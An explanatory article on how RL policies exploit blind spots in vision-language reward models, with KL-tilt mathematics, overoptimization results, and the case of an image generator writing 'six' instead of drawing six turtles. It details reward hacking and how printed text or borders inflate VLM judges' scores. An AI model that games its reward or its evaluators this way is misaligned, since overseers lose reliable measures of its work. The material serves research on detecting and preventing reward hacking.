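# How policies exploit what vision-language reward models fail to see

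## How a vision-language model is used as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called a *policy*, by scoring its attempts. Each attempt (a *rollout*) receives a number (the *reward*), and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In a video game, the program that runs the game supplies the reward. No such program scores a robot putting a lid on a pot or an image generator drawing a picture from a caption, so researchers increasingly get the reward from a *vision-language model* (VLM), a neural network that takes in images and text together. VLMs misread some images, and when these errors are consistent, training can steer the policy toward failed rollouts that the VLM scores as successes.

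The difficulty predates vision-language models. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described an experiment with DeepMind in which a human evaluator watched pairs of short clips and picked the one closer to the goal. A program fitted the reward function that best explained those choices, reinforcement learning trained the agent on that function, and the evaluator then received new pairs. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took one person less than an hour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the research paper on the method by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, reported that less than 1% of the agent's interactions needed human feedback.

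A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The evaluator saw only the camera's view, in which a hand in front of an object looks nearly the same as a hand around it. The researchers fixed this particular case by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, which suggests that the missing depth was the cause. The post illustrates the problem with one animation but doesn't measure it, since it gives no grasp rates.

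A VLM can misread a very similar scene. In one recording from *FailBench* (2026), a test of how reliably VLMs judge robot attempts, a gripper's jaws never closed. From one camera, some grapes appear to sit between the jaws, but two other cameras show them still on the table. The VLM received all three views and answered that the attempt had succeeded. FailBench collects verdicts on recorded attempts and trains no policy on them, so this was only an error of judgment. In the 2017 case, a policy was trained on the answers and learned to produce the misleading picture.

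### The training loop

Training repeats a short cycle. The policy produces a batch of rollouts. A *reward model*, meaning a learned model whose score the training is meant to raise, turns the images from each rollout into a number. An update then shifts the policy's parameters so that the actions behind high scores become more probable, and the changed policy produces the next batch. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, write the goal as finding the policy with the largest value of

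V = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards, and E is the average over the policy's rollouts. The task itself does not occur in this expression. It enters only through r, so a failed rollout and a successful one with the same score push the update equally hard. (Many set-ups also charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, a KL penalty, which limits how far the push can carry it.)

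An image generator can also fit into this loop if it is a diffusion model, which builds its picture over T steps. It starts from random noise and removes a little of the noise at each step. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each step as an action. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the last step, when the reward model scores the finished picture.

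There is a technical reason for cutting the process up like this. The update needs to know how probable the policy's choice was, and the probability of a whole finished image under a diffusion model is intractable. The probability of a single step is easy, because each step draws from a Gaussian distribution whose mean the network predicts. The simplest form of the update therefore follows the gradient

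∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) · r(x₀, c) ],

with c for the prompt, xₜ for the image when t steps remain and x₀ for the finished picture. Each term in the sum is the change in parameters that would make one denoising step more likely, and the final score multiplies all of them. A high-scoring picture thus reinforces every step that led to it, including any step that added a feature the reward model overrates. On three rewards that did not involve a chat model, Black and colleagues found this more effective than treating the whole image as a single action.

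The same method applies to robots. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller that denoises short sequences of arm movements, much as an image generator denoises pixels. The decision process includes the controller's five denoising steps. In this sense, a generated image and a robot episode are both rollouts with a score at the end.

### Four ways of getting a score

The oldest and simplest score in use comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and text into vectors in a shared space. CLIP is trained on captioned pictures so that matching images and captions have similar vectors. The score for an image and a sentence is the cosine similarity of their vectors. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) replaced the environment's reward with this score and left the rest of the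 learning algorithm unchanged. Their prompts were as short as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The program computes the text vector once, then compares stored frames with it in batches. The score measures how well a single frame fits a description, regardless of what happened before that frame or in what order.

A chat VLM, which answers questions about images in words, can serve as a *VLM judge* by answering whether an attempt succeeded. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, give such a model the instruction and the video of an episode, and it returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. They ask only once, at the end of each episode, to save computation. A graded version uses the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes". *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) describes VQAScore, which asks whether the image shows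 the content of the prompt and uses that probability as the reward. Black and colleagues instead asked LLaVA, an open VLM, what was happening in the image. The reward was how much of the prompt's meaning the description covered, as measured by BERTScore, a text-similarity metric. They noted that a detail earns reward only so far as it is "legible to the VLM".

Another family of image models learns from people's choices, much as the 2017 reward did. These models take a prompt and an image and output a single score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists the common ones: HPSv2 and PickScore, which adapt CLIP to human preference data, and ImageReward, which builds on BLIP, a similar image-and-text network. A common training rule for such data, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer image A to image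 B at 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Only the difference between the two scores matters, so the scores rank images but have no zero point that would mean "wrong".

The ranking also reflects taste as much as content. HPSv3, a later model in this family, learned from 1.3 million pairs. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* reports that HPSv3 agrees with human choices on 66.8% of one test set and scores 76.5% on tests of visual understanding, where guessing would score 50%. The paper proposes a competing model, but it rates HPSv3 as the best balanced of the existing ones.

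Robot researchers have trained models specifically to rate progress on a task. RoboReward takes a video of a whole episode and a text description of the task, and returns a grade from 1 to 5. Lee and colleagues trained it on 45,000 scored episodes. Since robot datasets contain mostly successes, they created failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it does not fulfil or cutting the video off early. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) used more than a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot. Its model takes a video and an instruction, and estimates progress and success for each frame. Given a second video, it also predicts which of the two shows the task done better.

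Robometer's progress labels are based on elapsed time. In an expert demonstration of T frames, frame t gets the label t/T, so the middle frame counts as half done whatever the arm is doing. The training data also contain rewound videos with falling labels, and videos paired with the wrong instruction and labelled zero, which should weaken the link between time and score. But the link seems hard to remove across the field. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, tested 27 evaluators on videos of real robots. Some videos showed a task going backwards or ending unfinished. For nearly two thirds of the evaluators, scores tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most of these videos.

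People use these scores to avoid hand-writing a reward function, which takes a lot of trial and error and breaks easily, or having a person label each attempt.

### From an error to exploitation

A *false positive* is a failed rollout that the reward model scores as a success. Rewarding a failure makes it more likely after the next update, so a false positive does more harm in training than an unrecognised success, which withholds a reward.

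A reward model's errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. Random errors would favour no behaviour on average, so they would mostly make training slower and noisier. A *blind spot* is a kind of image or event that the reward model consistently misjudges, and training can push the policy toward behaviour that exploits it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), an overview of AI agents that act in the physical world, warns that a search can end up selecting candidates that exploit such a recurring error over candidates that do the task.

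What the reward model fails to see depends on the prompt and camera as well as the model itself. The same overview reports a benchmark by Jeung and colleagues on which GPT-5.1, an OpenAI chat model, graded robot videos under several rewordings of each instruction. On 15.3% of the 613 videos where only the vocabulary changed, it graded the same attempt a failure under one wording and a success under another. A training run normally fixes one wording at the start, so mistakes that may look random across wordings recur throughout training.

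A reward model can be accurate on held-out episodes and still be exploited. Lee and colleagues found some evidence that accuracy matters when they compared reward models at different stages of training on three simulated tasks. The models with smaller errors on held-out episodes gave better policies (a correlation of 0.83). But a held-out set contains only rollouts that have already been recorded, and a policy produces new ones as it trains. According to the survey by Liang and colleagues, a model used to pick the best of several finished attempts only has to rank them correctly. Training a policy on the model's score is far more demanding, because the policy searches for attempts in which motion, elapsed time or appearance does not reflect the actual state of the task. The accuracy a reward model needs therefore grows with the *optimization pressure*, meaning how far training moves the policy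 toward higher reward. None of the 27 evaluators met the survey's requirements for a reward used in step-by-step training.

Hong and colleagues define *reward hacking* as optimizing an imperfect stand-in so that performance on the true objective gets worse. This is slightly too narrow for robots, where the success rate can rise while one particular kind of failure also becomes more common. To cover both cases, reward hacking can be defined more widely as a policy gaining reward through the reward model's errors while either the intended outcome does not improve or a specific failure becomes more common.

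Showing that this has happened takes two measurements over the course of training. The reward has to rise. And a measure that does not depend on the reward model has to stay flat, fall, or reveal a specific failure that is growing. For a judge that answers 1 or 0, simple arithmetic shows why the pair is needed. If s is the true success rate, a the share of successes that the judge accepts and b the share of failures that it accepts, then

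average reward = s·a + (1 − s)·b.

The average can rise because s rises, which is the intended outcome, or because b rises, and the reward curve alone does not show which. When s is zero, all of the reward comes from false positives. Gumbsch and colleagues observed this with a simulated robot arm whose reward rose although it never completed the task. Hong and colleagues observed s falling as the reward rose in image generators, which improved on the score they were trained on and declined on others. Luo and colleagues found a robot that opened both the right drawer and the wrong drawer more often.

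The independent measure, or *ground truth*, is best taken from data the reward model never receives. Luo and colleagues use the positions and contacts of objects inside the simulator. Without such a record, people have to judge the results themselves, as one rater did for the humanoid poses of Rocamonde and colleagues, who acknowledge that their procedure is basic and might be biased. Other reward models are a weaker check because they may score the same images incorrectly. When success and a type of failure rise together, a control run can help identify the cause. Luo and colleagues repeated their training with the simulator's own completion signal as the reward. Success rose without a significant rise in wrong-drawer failures, which suggests that the learned reward, rather than the training algorithm, had caused the original increase in those failures.

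Several results can resemble exploitation but fail this test. If reward and success both stay flat, the policy has not learned. If a judge errs on recorded attempts, as with the grapes, the judge is unreliable, but no policy has exploited its errors. A judge can also miss a growing share of failures during training without being exploited. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot controller only on the simulator's verdicts and recorded a VLM judge's answers without using them for training. The controller improved greatly, and the judge accepted a larger fraction of the remaining failures.

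## How optimization turns a misjudgement into learned behaviour

When a policy trains on a reward model's scores, how common a misjudged kind of rollout becomes depends on its score, how often the policy produced it at the start, and how strongly training optimizes for reward. For training with a KL penalty, one formula combines these factors.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Write π₀ for the initial policy, π for the policy in training and τ for a rollout. Training then maximizes

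J(π) = E_π[ r(τ) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward. The second is the KL penalty, which uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E_π[ log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) ) ],

which is the average logarithm of the factor by which training has made the policy's rollouts more likely. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero. A policy that now does all the time what it used to do in 1% of its rollouts has moved by log 100, or about 4.6 units (called nats). Since β is the price of moving, 1/β serves as a measure of optimization pressure.

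*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on training language models from human preferences, derives the best policy for this objective in a few lines. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially the same proof for whole sequences of states, which suits robot episodes. The first step puts both terms under one average:

J(π) = E_π[ r(τ) − β log( π(τ) / π₀(τ) ) ].

Because r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

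J(π) = −β · E_π[ log( π(τ) / ( π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) ) ) ].

The inner denominator would itself be a policy if its values summed to 1 over all rollouts. Dividing it by its sum, Z, turns it into one:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z.

Substituting Z·π* for the denominator leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z depends only on the initial policy and the reward, so training cannot change the first term. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are the same. The best policy is therefore π*: each rollout's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). This reweighting is called the *exponential tilt*. For any two rollouts A and B it gives

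π*(A) / π*(B) = [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β ).

This ratio does not include the true outcome. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the initial policy as a prior belief and the reward as evidence that updates it. In this interpretation, a misjudgement is false evidence, and stronger optimization gives it more weight.

### Weak and strong pressure

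People usually care about kinds of outcome, not single rollouts. Let c be such a class, say all the episodes in which the robot drops the object, and p₀(c) its share of the initial policy's rollouts. Adding up the tilt over the class gives its new share,

p(c) = p₀(c) · E₀[ exp(r/β) | c ] / E₀[ exp(r/β) ],

where E₀ averages over the initial policy's rollouts. Under weak pressure r/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so that

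p(c) ≈ p₀(c) · [ 1 + ( E₀[r | c] − E₀[r] ) / β ].

So under weak pressure a class grows exactly when its mean reward exceeds the mean over all rollouts.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives this condition for language models that learn to agree with a user's false beliefs. If p is the initial share of responses that agree, and g is their mean reward minus that of the other responses, the share changes by about p(1 − p)g/β. The frequency of a behaviour therefore changes little at first if the policy almost never or almost always shows it.

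Comparing a class with all rollouts assumes that it can replace any of them, which isn't always true. If a robot picks one of two cubes by its position and then stacks it, stacking the wrong cube mostly replaces stacking the right one. Luo and colleagues therefore compare a class only with the rollouts it can replace, and the same rule holds within that smaller set.

An invented example shows how the formula behaves. Suppose that 10% of a robot's initial rollouts are successes, which the reward model scores at .90. Another 10% are plausible failures that score .85. In 1% of rollouts the reward model badly misreads a failure and scores it .95. The remaining 79% are plain failures with a score of .10. The tilt then gives these shares, in percent:

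| Pressure (1/β) | Successes | Plausible failures | Misread failures | Plain failures | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (initial policy) | 10 | 10 | 1 | 79 | .26 |
| 2 | 28 | 25 | 3 | 44 | .54 |
| 10 | 56 | 34 | 9 | 0 | .89 |
| 23 | 61 | 19 | 19 | 0 | .90 |
| 100 | 6 | 0 | 94 | 0 | .95 |

At a pressure of 2, successes have nearly tripled, and plausible failures have grown two and a half times even though every success scores higher than they do. Plausible failures grow because their score of .85 is above the overall mean of .26, and both classes grow at the expense of plain failures. Someone who tracked only the success rate would think that training was going well. If plausible failures had competed only with successes, they would have shrunk slightly, from 50% of the two classes combined to about 47%.

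Under strong pressure, misread failures overtake successes, even though they start out ten times rarer and score only .05 higher. The success rate peaks at a pressure of about 23 and then falls, while the mean reward keeps rising. Misread failures become more common than successes at about 46. At 100, the difference in score has multiplied the initial ratio between them by exp(5), or about 148, so misread failures are almost fifteen times as common as successes. If they had made up one rollout in a million at the start, instead of one in a hundred, they would still have overtaken successes at about 230, because the pressure required grows only with the logarithm of their initial rarity.

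The direction of a change can also reverse as pressure grows. All failures together make up 90% of the initial rollouts, 39% at a pressure of 23 and 94% at a pressure of 100. The weak-pressure rule correctly predicts the initial fall, because failures have a far lower mean reward than successes. Shapira and colleagues warn that as pressure grows, a few very high scores can outweigh a low average. Comparing mean rewards is therefore a sound test only under weak pressure, since the highest-scoring rollouts matter most when pressure is strong.

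### What the formula leaves out

The tilt is an idealized end point. Shapira and colleagues note that algorithms such as PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, approximate it when they run to near convergence with a flexible enough network. A network shares its parameters across situations, so it can't adjust the probability of each rollout separately. Many training runs also have no explicit penalty for leaving the initial policy, and in those runs the optimization pressure depends on when training stops.

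A more serious limit is that the formula only multiplies existing probabilities, so a rollout with zero probability stays at zero. Most policies add random noise to their actions, which gives a great many movements a tiny chance of occurring, so in practice the limit is which rollouts people see. If an error occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, a sample of 500 will miss it about 95% of the time.

Real training also produces new behaviour. Each update starts from the policy the last one produced, so a modest change can lead to behaviour that the initial policy almost never showed. Inspecting the initial rollouts can therefore miss the error that the policy later learns to exploit. Luo and colleagues call the tilt a first-order description for this reason, although it gave the right direction for every significant change in their fully trained robots.

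### General results on overoptimization

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) asked when it is safe to optimize a *proxy*, the reward used in training, without limit. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. Across all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant or, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias describe the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the proxy ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward.

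Optimization can eliminate successes even when the reward model ranks every success above every failure. This ranking holds in the invented robot example once the misread failures are left out. A policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise fails plainly has an average reward of .50, while a policy that produces only plausible failures averages .85. Optimizing for average reward therefore favors the second policy, even though it never succeeds.

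The theorem proves that such pairs of policies exist, but not that training will move from one to the other. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to an initial policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and the optimized policy must earn less true reward than the initial one did. In the invented example, the reward and the outcome initially correlate at about .67, which looks respectable. The success rate starts falling at a pressure of 23, but by this definition hacking begins only at about 90, where the rate drops back below 10%. A definition that also counts the growth of a specific failure already applies at a pressure of 2.

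*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how the true reward changes as language models are optimized against a proxy. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of the pairs for testing, and trained smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized language models against these proxies by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

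The gold score first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for constants fitted to each set-up, the curves were

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d).

For best-of-n, the gold score therefore peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The curve fitted to data with n up to 1,000 also predicted later results at n = 60,000 well. Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance.

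In these experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score the policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues suspect that this result is sensitive to their settings. The result is consistent with the tilt, where β sets how far the policy moves but doesn't change the ranking of the rollouts.

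Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain the fall in the gold score. If the gold score were also normally distributed, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for high noise. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy, or half as much if the gold score and the noise had equal variance, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore conclude that the noise must have some other distribution or that another kind of error is at work. Blind spots are an obvious candidate in reward models that take images as input, since the errors they cause depend on what the picture contains.

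Aouad and colleagues worked out how far a policy can usefully move for a given amount of preference data. In their model a policy chooses among responses whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model has learned from M comparisons and the policy may move by at most K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

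where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond K ≈ log(pM), moving further cannot raise this ceiling, and it adds the risk of exploiting the proxy's errors. More data helps slowly: ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more nats. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, this square-root-of-a-logarithm law explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

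Both sets of experiments used text and treated another model's score as the truth, so the exact curves may not carry over to images or robots. The assumption of independent rewards is also strong, because it means that comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Real reward models generalize from their training examples, and a blind spot is a case where they generalize wrongly.

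*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025), cited by Luo and colleagues, shows that a learned reward can have a low training error and still lead to high *regret*, the shortfall from the best true reward a policy could have earned. The tilt shows one way this happens. An average error weights each kind of rollout by its share of the collected data. In the invented example, the misread failures are 1% of the rollouts, so they add less than 0.01 to the average error however wrong their scores are. A randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure in 89 of 90 comparisons, but after strong optimization the misread failures make up 94% of what the robot does.

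### Following the reward model's own gradient

The policy-gradient update described earlier needs only the scores of finished rollouts. Image generators allow a more direct method. A reward model is usually a differentiable network, so a program can calculate how the score would change with each pixel. If the program can also trace the pixels back through the generator, it can calculate how the score would change with each of the generator's parameters θ. With x for an image and z for the random noise from which the generator g makes it, the two updates follow

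policy gradient: E[ r(x) · ∇ log p(x) ]
reward gradient: E[ ∇ r(g(z)) ],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ.

The second method may be easier to hack, because the gradient gives the pixel changes that raise the score fastest, whether or not a person would notice them. As a rough illustration, suppose that all 786,432 values in a 512 by 512 colour image affect the score equally strongly, and that each shifts by the same tiny amount. If every shift goes in the direction that raises the score, the combined effect is about 890 times (the square root of 786,432) the typical effect of shifts in random directions. Policy-gradient training has to find such a pattern by trial and error.

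But for a differentiable reward, both expressions equal the slope of the same average reward, although one is noisier to estimate. With enough rollouts per update, the two methods would push the generator in the same direction, and under the same KL penalty they have the same optimum, π*. So the mathematics supports the narrower claim that following the reward gradient can reach an error in fewer updates. In practice, this could still determine whether a run is hacked at all, because a policy gradient with a limited number of rollouts may never find a very fine pixel pattern.

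A fair experiment would use the same generator and reward model for both methods and compare the true quality of the images at equal reward, rather than after equal numbers of updates. Gao and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n. Reinforcement learning moved much further in KL divergence for the same amount of optimization, so at equal divergence it seemed slower to improve and to overoptimize. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Neither method used the reward model's gradient, so the claim that gradient training is easier to hack remains an untested inference here.

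A policy can't always be trained by following the reward's gradient. A judge's verdict of 1 or 0 has no useful gradient, and for a physical robot, we can't calculate gradients from the camera's pixels back through the moving objects to the motor commands.

### Measuring reward hacking

The most direct measure of exploitation is the gap between the reward and the ground truth. Gao and colleagues set the initial policy's average to zero on both the proxy and gold scales, then use the gap that opens between them to measure how much the policy exploits the proxy. In the invented example, where both quantities run from 0 to 1, the gap between mean reward and success rate grows from .16 at the start to .26 at a pressure of 2 and .88 at a pressure of 100.

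For a judge that answers 1 or 0, the earlier formula for the average reward, with success rate s and acceptance rates a for successes and b for failures, gives

average reward − s = (1 − s)·b − s·(1 − a).

The gap between the judged and true success rates is the share of rollouts that are false positives minus the share that are unrecognised successes, so the two errors can cancel. If half of all rollouts succeed and the judge mislabels a fifth of the successes and a fifth of the failures, the gap is zero even though 10% of all rollouts are false positives. The two errors affect training differently, so it's safer to report them separately.

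*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) proposes measures that compare a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning. The *reward hacking rate* is the share of the trained model's answers that an evaluator not used in training classifies as hacking. The *newly rewarded failure rate* is the same share among answers that earn a higher training reward than the starting model's answer to the same question. If 20% of all answers are hacks but 40% of the answers with a higher reward are, hacks were more likely than other answers to gain reward.

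The second measure is useful, but it shows less than its name implies. It requires the reward to have risen but doesn't require the starting model to have answered correctly, so some of these failures may be old ones that now score higher. A stricter count would include only cases where the reward rose and a success turned into a failure.

Yao and colleagues also report a *reward–oracle gap*, which is the average change in the evaluator's own quality score on a scale of 0 to 10. Despite its name, it doesn't include the training reward. Their *worse rate* is the share of answers whose quality score fell. It can reveal damage that the average hides, since large gains on some questions can offset losses on many others.

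All of these measures depend on the evaluator's accuracy. Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B, a large chat VLM, which they acknowledge is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. Images that both it and the reward model misread would make the measured rate of hacking too low.

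## An image generator that writes the number instead of drawing the animals

In 2023, Black and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion v1.4, an open image generator, with a reward from the vision-language model LLaVA. The training worked on most prompts, but when a prompt asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture. Both models are now long out of date.

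### A reward based on a description

The reward was the BERTScore match between the prompt and LLaVA's description of the image. BERTScore turns each word into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. With P for the prompt's words and D for the description's, the version used here, called recall, is roughly

recall = (1/|P|) · Σₚ max_d cos(p, d),

where p runs over P and d over D. For each word of the prompt, the formula takes the most similar word in the description, and then it averages these similarities. A description that leaves out part of the prompt therefore costs reward, while one that mentions extra things costs almost nothing.

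No step compares the image itself with the prompt. If the picture shows a dolphin on a bicycle but LLaVA describes a fish in water, the picture gets no credit for the bicycle. It does get credit if LLaVA mentions a bicycle that isn't there.

The main experiment used 45 common animals and three activities (riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes), with 256 new images in each round of training. The images came to match their prompts much better. BERTScore rose less strikingly, which Black and colleagues attribute to the metric, because small differences in score can reflect large differences in meaning. Before training, the generator had never successfully drawn "a dolphin riding a bike". Black and colleagues argue that this prompt would probably not have improved in isolation, because no image would have received a reward, and that it benefited from what the generator learned on other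 prompts. Training also improved results for subjects and activities it had not included, such as a duck taking an exam.

Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, though nobody had asked for this. Black and colleagues offer two explanations, neither of which they tested. Animals doing household chores may mostly appear as cartoons in the generator's original training data, or LLaVA may find simple cartoons easier to recognise. Even if the second explanation is right, the change of style is a side effect and not reward hacking, since the pictures increasingly showed what the prompts described.

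### Six turtles

For prompts of the form "n animals", the generator produced text that loosely resembled the number. In the published example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above a picture of eight turtles. The generator still drew turtles, but only the text matched the "six". In a prompt as short as "six turtles", the number is one of two words, so it determines half of the recall average.

Black and colleagues explain that LLaVA interpreted the text as the number of animals. But the reward could also have been high if LLaVA had correctly described "eight turtles under the words 'six turtles'", because that description contains both words of the prompt and so would have nearly perfect recall. In that case, though the image would still be a false positive, the fault would lie in comparing word lists, and asking LLaVA directly how many turtles it saw might have fixed it.

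The evidence is a set of example images in an appendix. Black and colleagues don't report how often the generator wrote numbers, how often it drew the right number of animals before and after training, or how the reward changed on these prompts. They also ran no control, such as erasing the text and scoring the same pictures again. The images make exploitation very plausible, but establishing it would require measuring both the reward and how often the generator drew the right number of animals over the course of training.

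The researchers chose not to study overoptimization. They picked the last saved version of each model before it began to deteriorate, instead of using a KL penalty. Their one quantitative check used a different reward, ImageReward, and tracked a separate predictor of how attractive people find a picture. For "four wolves in the park", the predicted attractiveness fell within 25,000 reward queries, but this score can't show whether the pictures contained four wolves.

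The same appendix describes a different kind of failure, in which the reward was *incompressibility*, the size of the picture as a JPEG file at a fixed resolution. The generator ended up producing pure noise, which compresses badly. The files really were large, so the reward was measured correctly and the problem was the goal itself. With the turtles, the goal was reasonable, and a judge that counted correctly would have withheld the reward.

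Text can also crowd out the rest of a picture when the reward software reads it correctly. *GDRO* (2026) describes image generators trained with a reward from optical character recognition (OCR), software that reads text in images. Under one training method, the generator made the requested words larger and bolder until other parts of the scene, which the OCR score did not measure, disappeared.

### Why a written word can outweigh an object

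Black and colleagues call the turtle picture a *typographic attack*. The term comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which found single units in CLIP's image network that respond to an idea in whatever form it appears. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, one unit responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$".

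CLIP's training on captioned pictures probably encourages units that respond to both an object and its printed name, because the words on a sign, book cover or package often appear in the caption, and reading them is an efficient way to match the picture to it. The final score is close to a weighted sum of these units, so it does not show whether a unit responded to the object or to its name. A printed name can also be a stronger signal than the object, which may be small, partly hidden or easily confused with something similar.

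To measure the effect, Goh and colleagues printed a word at eight fixed places on each of 1,000 photographs and checked whether a classifier built on CLIP switched to the class they were aiming for. One photograph of a chihuahua went from 17.5% "Chihuahua" to 83.7% "pizza" once the word "pizza" covered it. These were the results for four of the attacks:

| Target class | Text added | Pixels changed | Attacks that succeeded |
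|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues searched for words that worked well, so the rates apply to strong attacks rather than to arbitrary words. LLaVA uses a CLIP encoder to process images, so a similar weakness is unsurprising.

### How a generator can find the attack

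Typographic attacks require no knowledge of a model's internals. Goh and colleagues also carried them out with handwritten labels on household objects, and remark that a six-year-old could do the same. A policy-gradient update likewise needs only the score of each finished image. The generator can learn the attack only if it sometimes produces something like writing and LLaVA's description of that image scores above the average for the prompt.

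Image generators sometimes produce text that the prompt didn't request. In *StepX-OPD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 4,899 images with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a later model in the same family, from prompts that gave no reason to expect text. Text appeared in 166 of the images. In 21 images, or about one in 233 of the total, it repeated part of the prompt. By the tilt formula, a class of images that rare would make up half of all images once its reward advantage reached about 5.4 times β.

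Black and colleagues also adjusted the reward, which helps rare behaviour stand out. For each prompt, they subtracted the average reward and divided by the standard deviation. If nearly every picture for "six turtles" has the wrong number of turtles, the rewards for that prompt are all similar, so a picture containing a vague "six" can get a large adjusted reward even though its raw advantage is small. The next version of the generator then writes slightly more often or more legibly, and the cycle repeats. This account is a reconstruction, because Black and colleagues didn't publish the intermediate stages. It fits the odd spelling, since the reward favoured text that LLaVA could interpret, and more accurate spelling added little or no reward.

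Wang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau that found similar behavior in methods that can use the judge's internals. These methods repeatedly adjust an image to raise its CLIP score. Given a single word as the prompt, they spelled out the word in the picture.

### Text and VLM judges since 2025

Newer VLMs can still be misled by text in images. In *Fooling the LVLM Judges*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested eight VLMs as graders of generated images. They made 500 pictures, many deliberately departing from their instructions, and asked each VLM to score how well each picture matched its instruction. Then they altered the pictures without improving the match and had the VLMs score them again. The alterations included printing the whole instruction on the picture, printing the words "Reference Image" on it, and adding a black border. The table gives the lowest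 and highest change in average score across five types of picture, including people, animals and indoor scenes.

| Judge | Instruction printed | "Reference Image" printed | Black border |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +4% to +7% | −2% to +6% | +2% to +11% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +3% to +11% | 0% to +6% | +2% to +17% |
| GPT-4o | +8% to +44% | −8% to 0% | −6% to +14% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | +6% to +13% | −2% to +1% | +1% to +5% |
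| LLaVA-1.5-13B | +39% to +110% | +7% to +37% | +1% to +21% |

Printing the instruction raised the average score for every judge and every type of picture. The other two columns help show whether the content of the text was responsible. The content clearly mattered for GPT-4o, Qwen and LLaVA, because the instruction raised their scores far more than the irrelevant phrase did. The evidence is weaker for the two GPT-4.1 models. An empty black border often raised their scores as much as the instruction did, so some of the increase may come from any visible change to the picture.

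The percentage increases are also relative to low scores. LLaVA's average score for animals rose from 0.83 to 1.74 points, which would change the ranking of many pictures. GPT-4.1's rose from 1.17 to 1.24. An increase that small would matter mainly when the generator almost never produces a correct picture, because a correct picture should score much higher than one that relies on the text. That may well be the case for prompts that ask for an exact number of animals.

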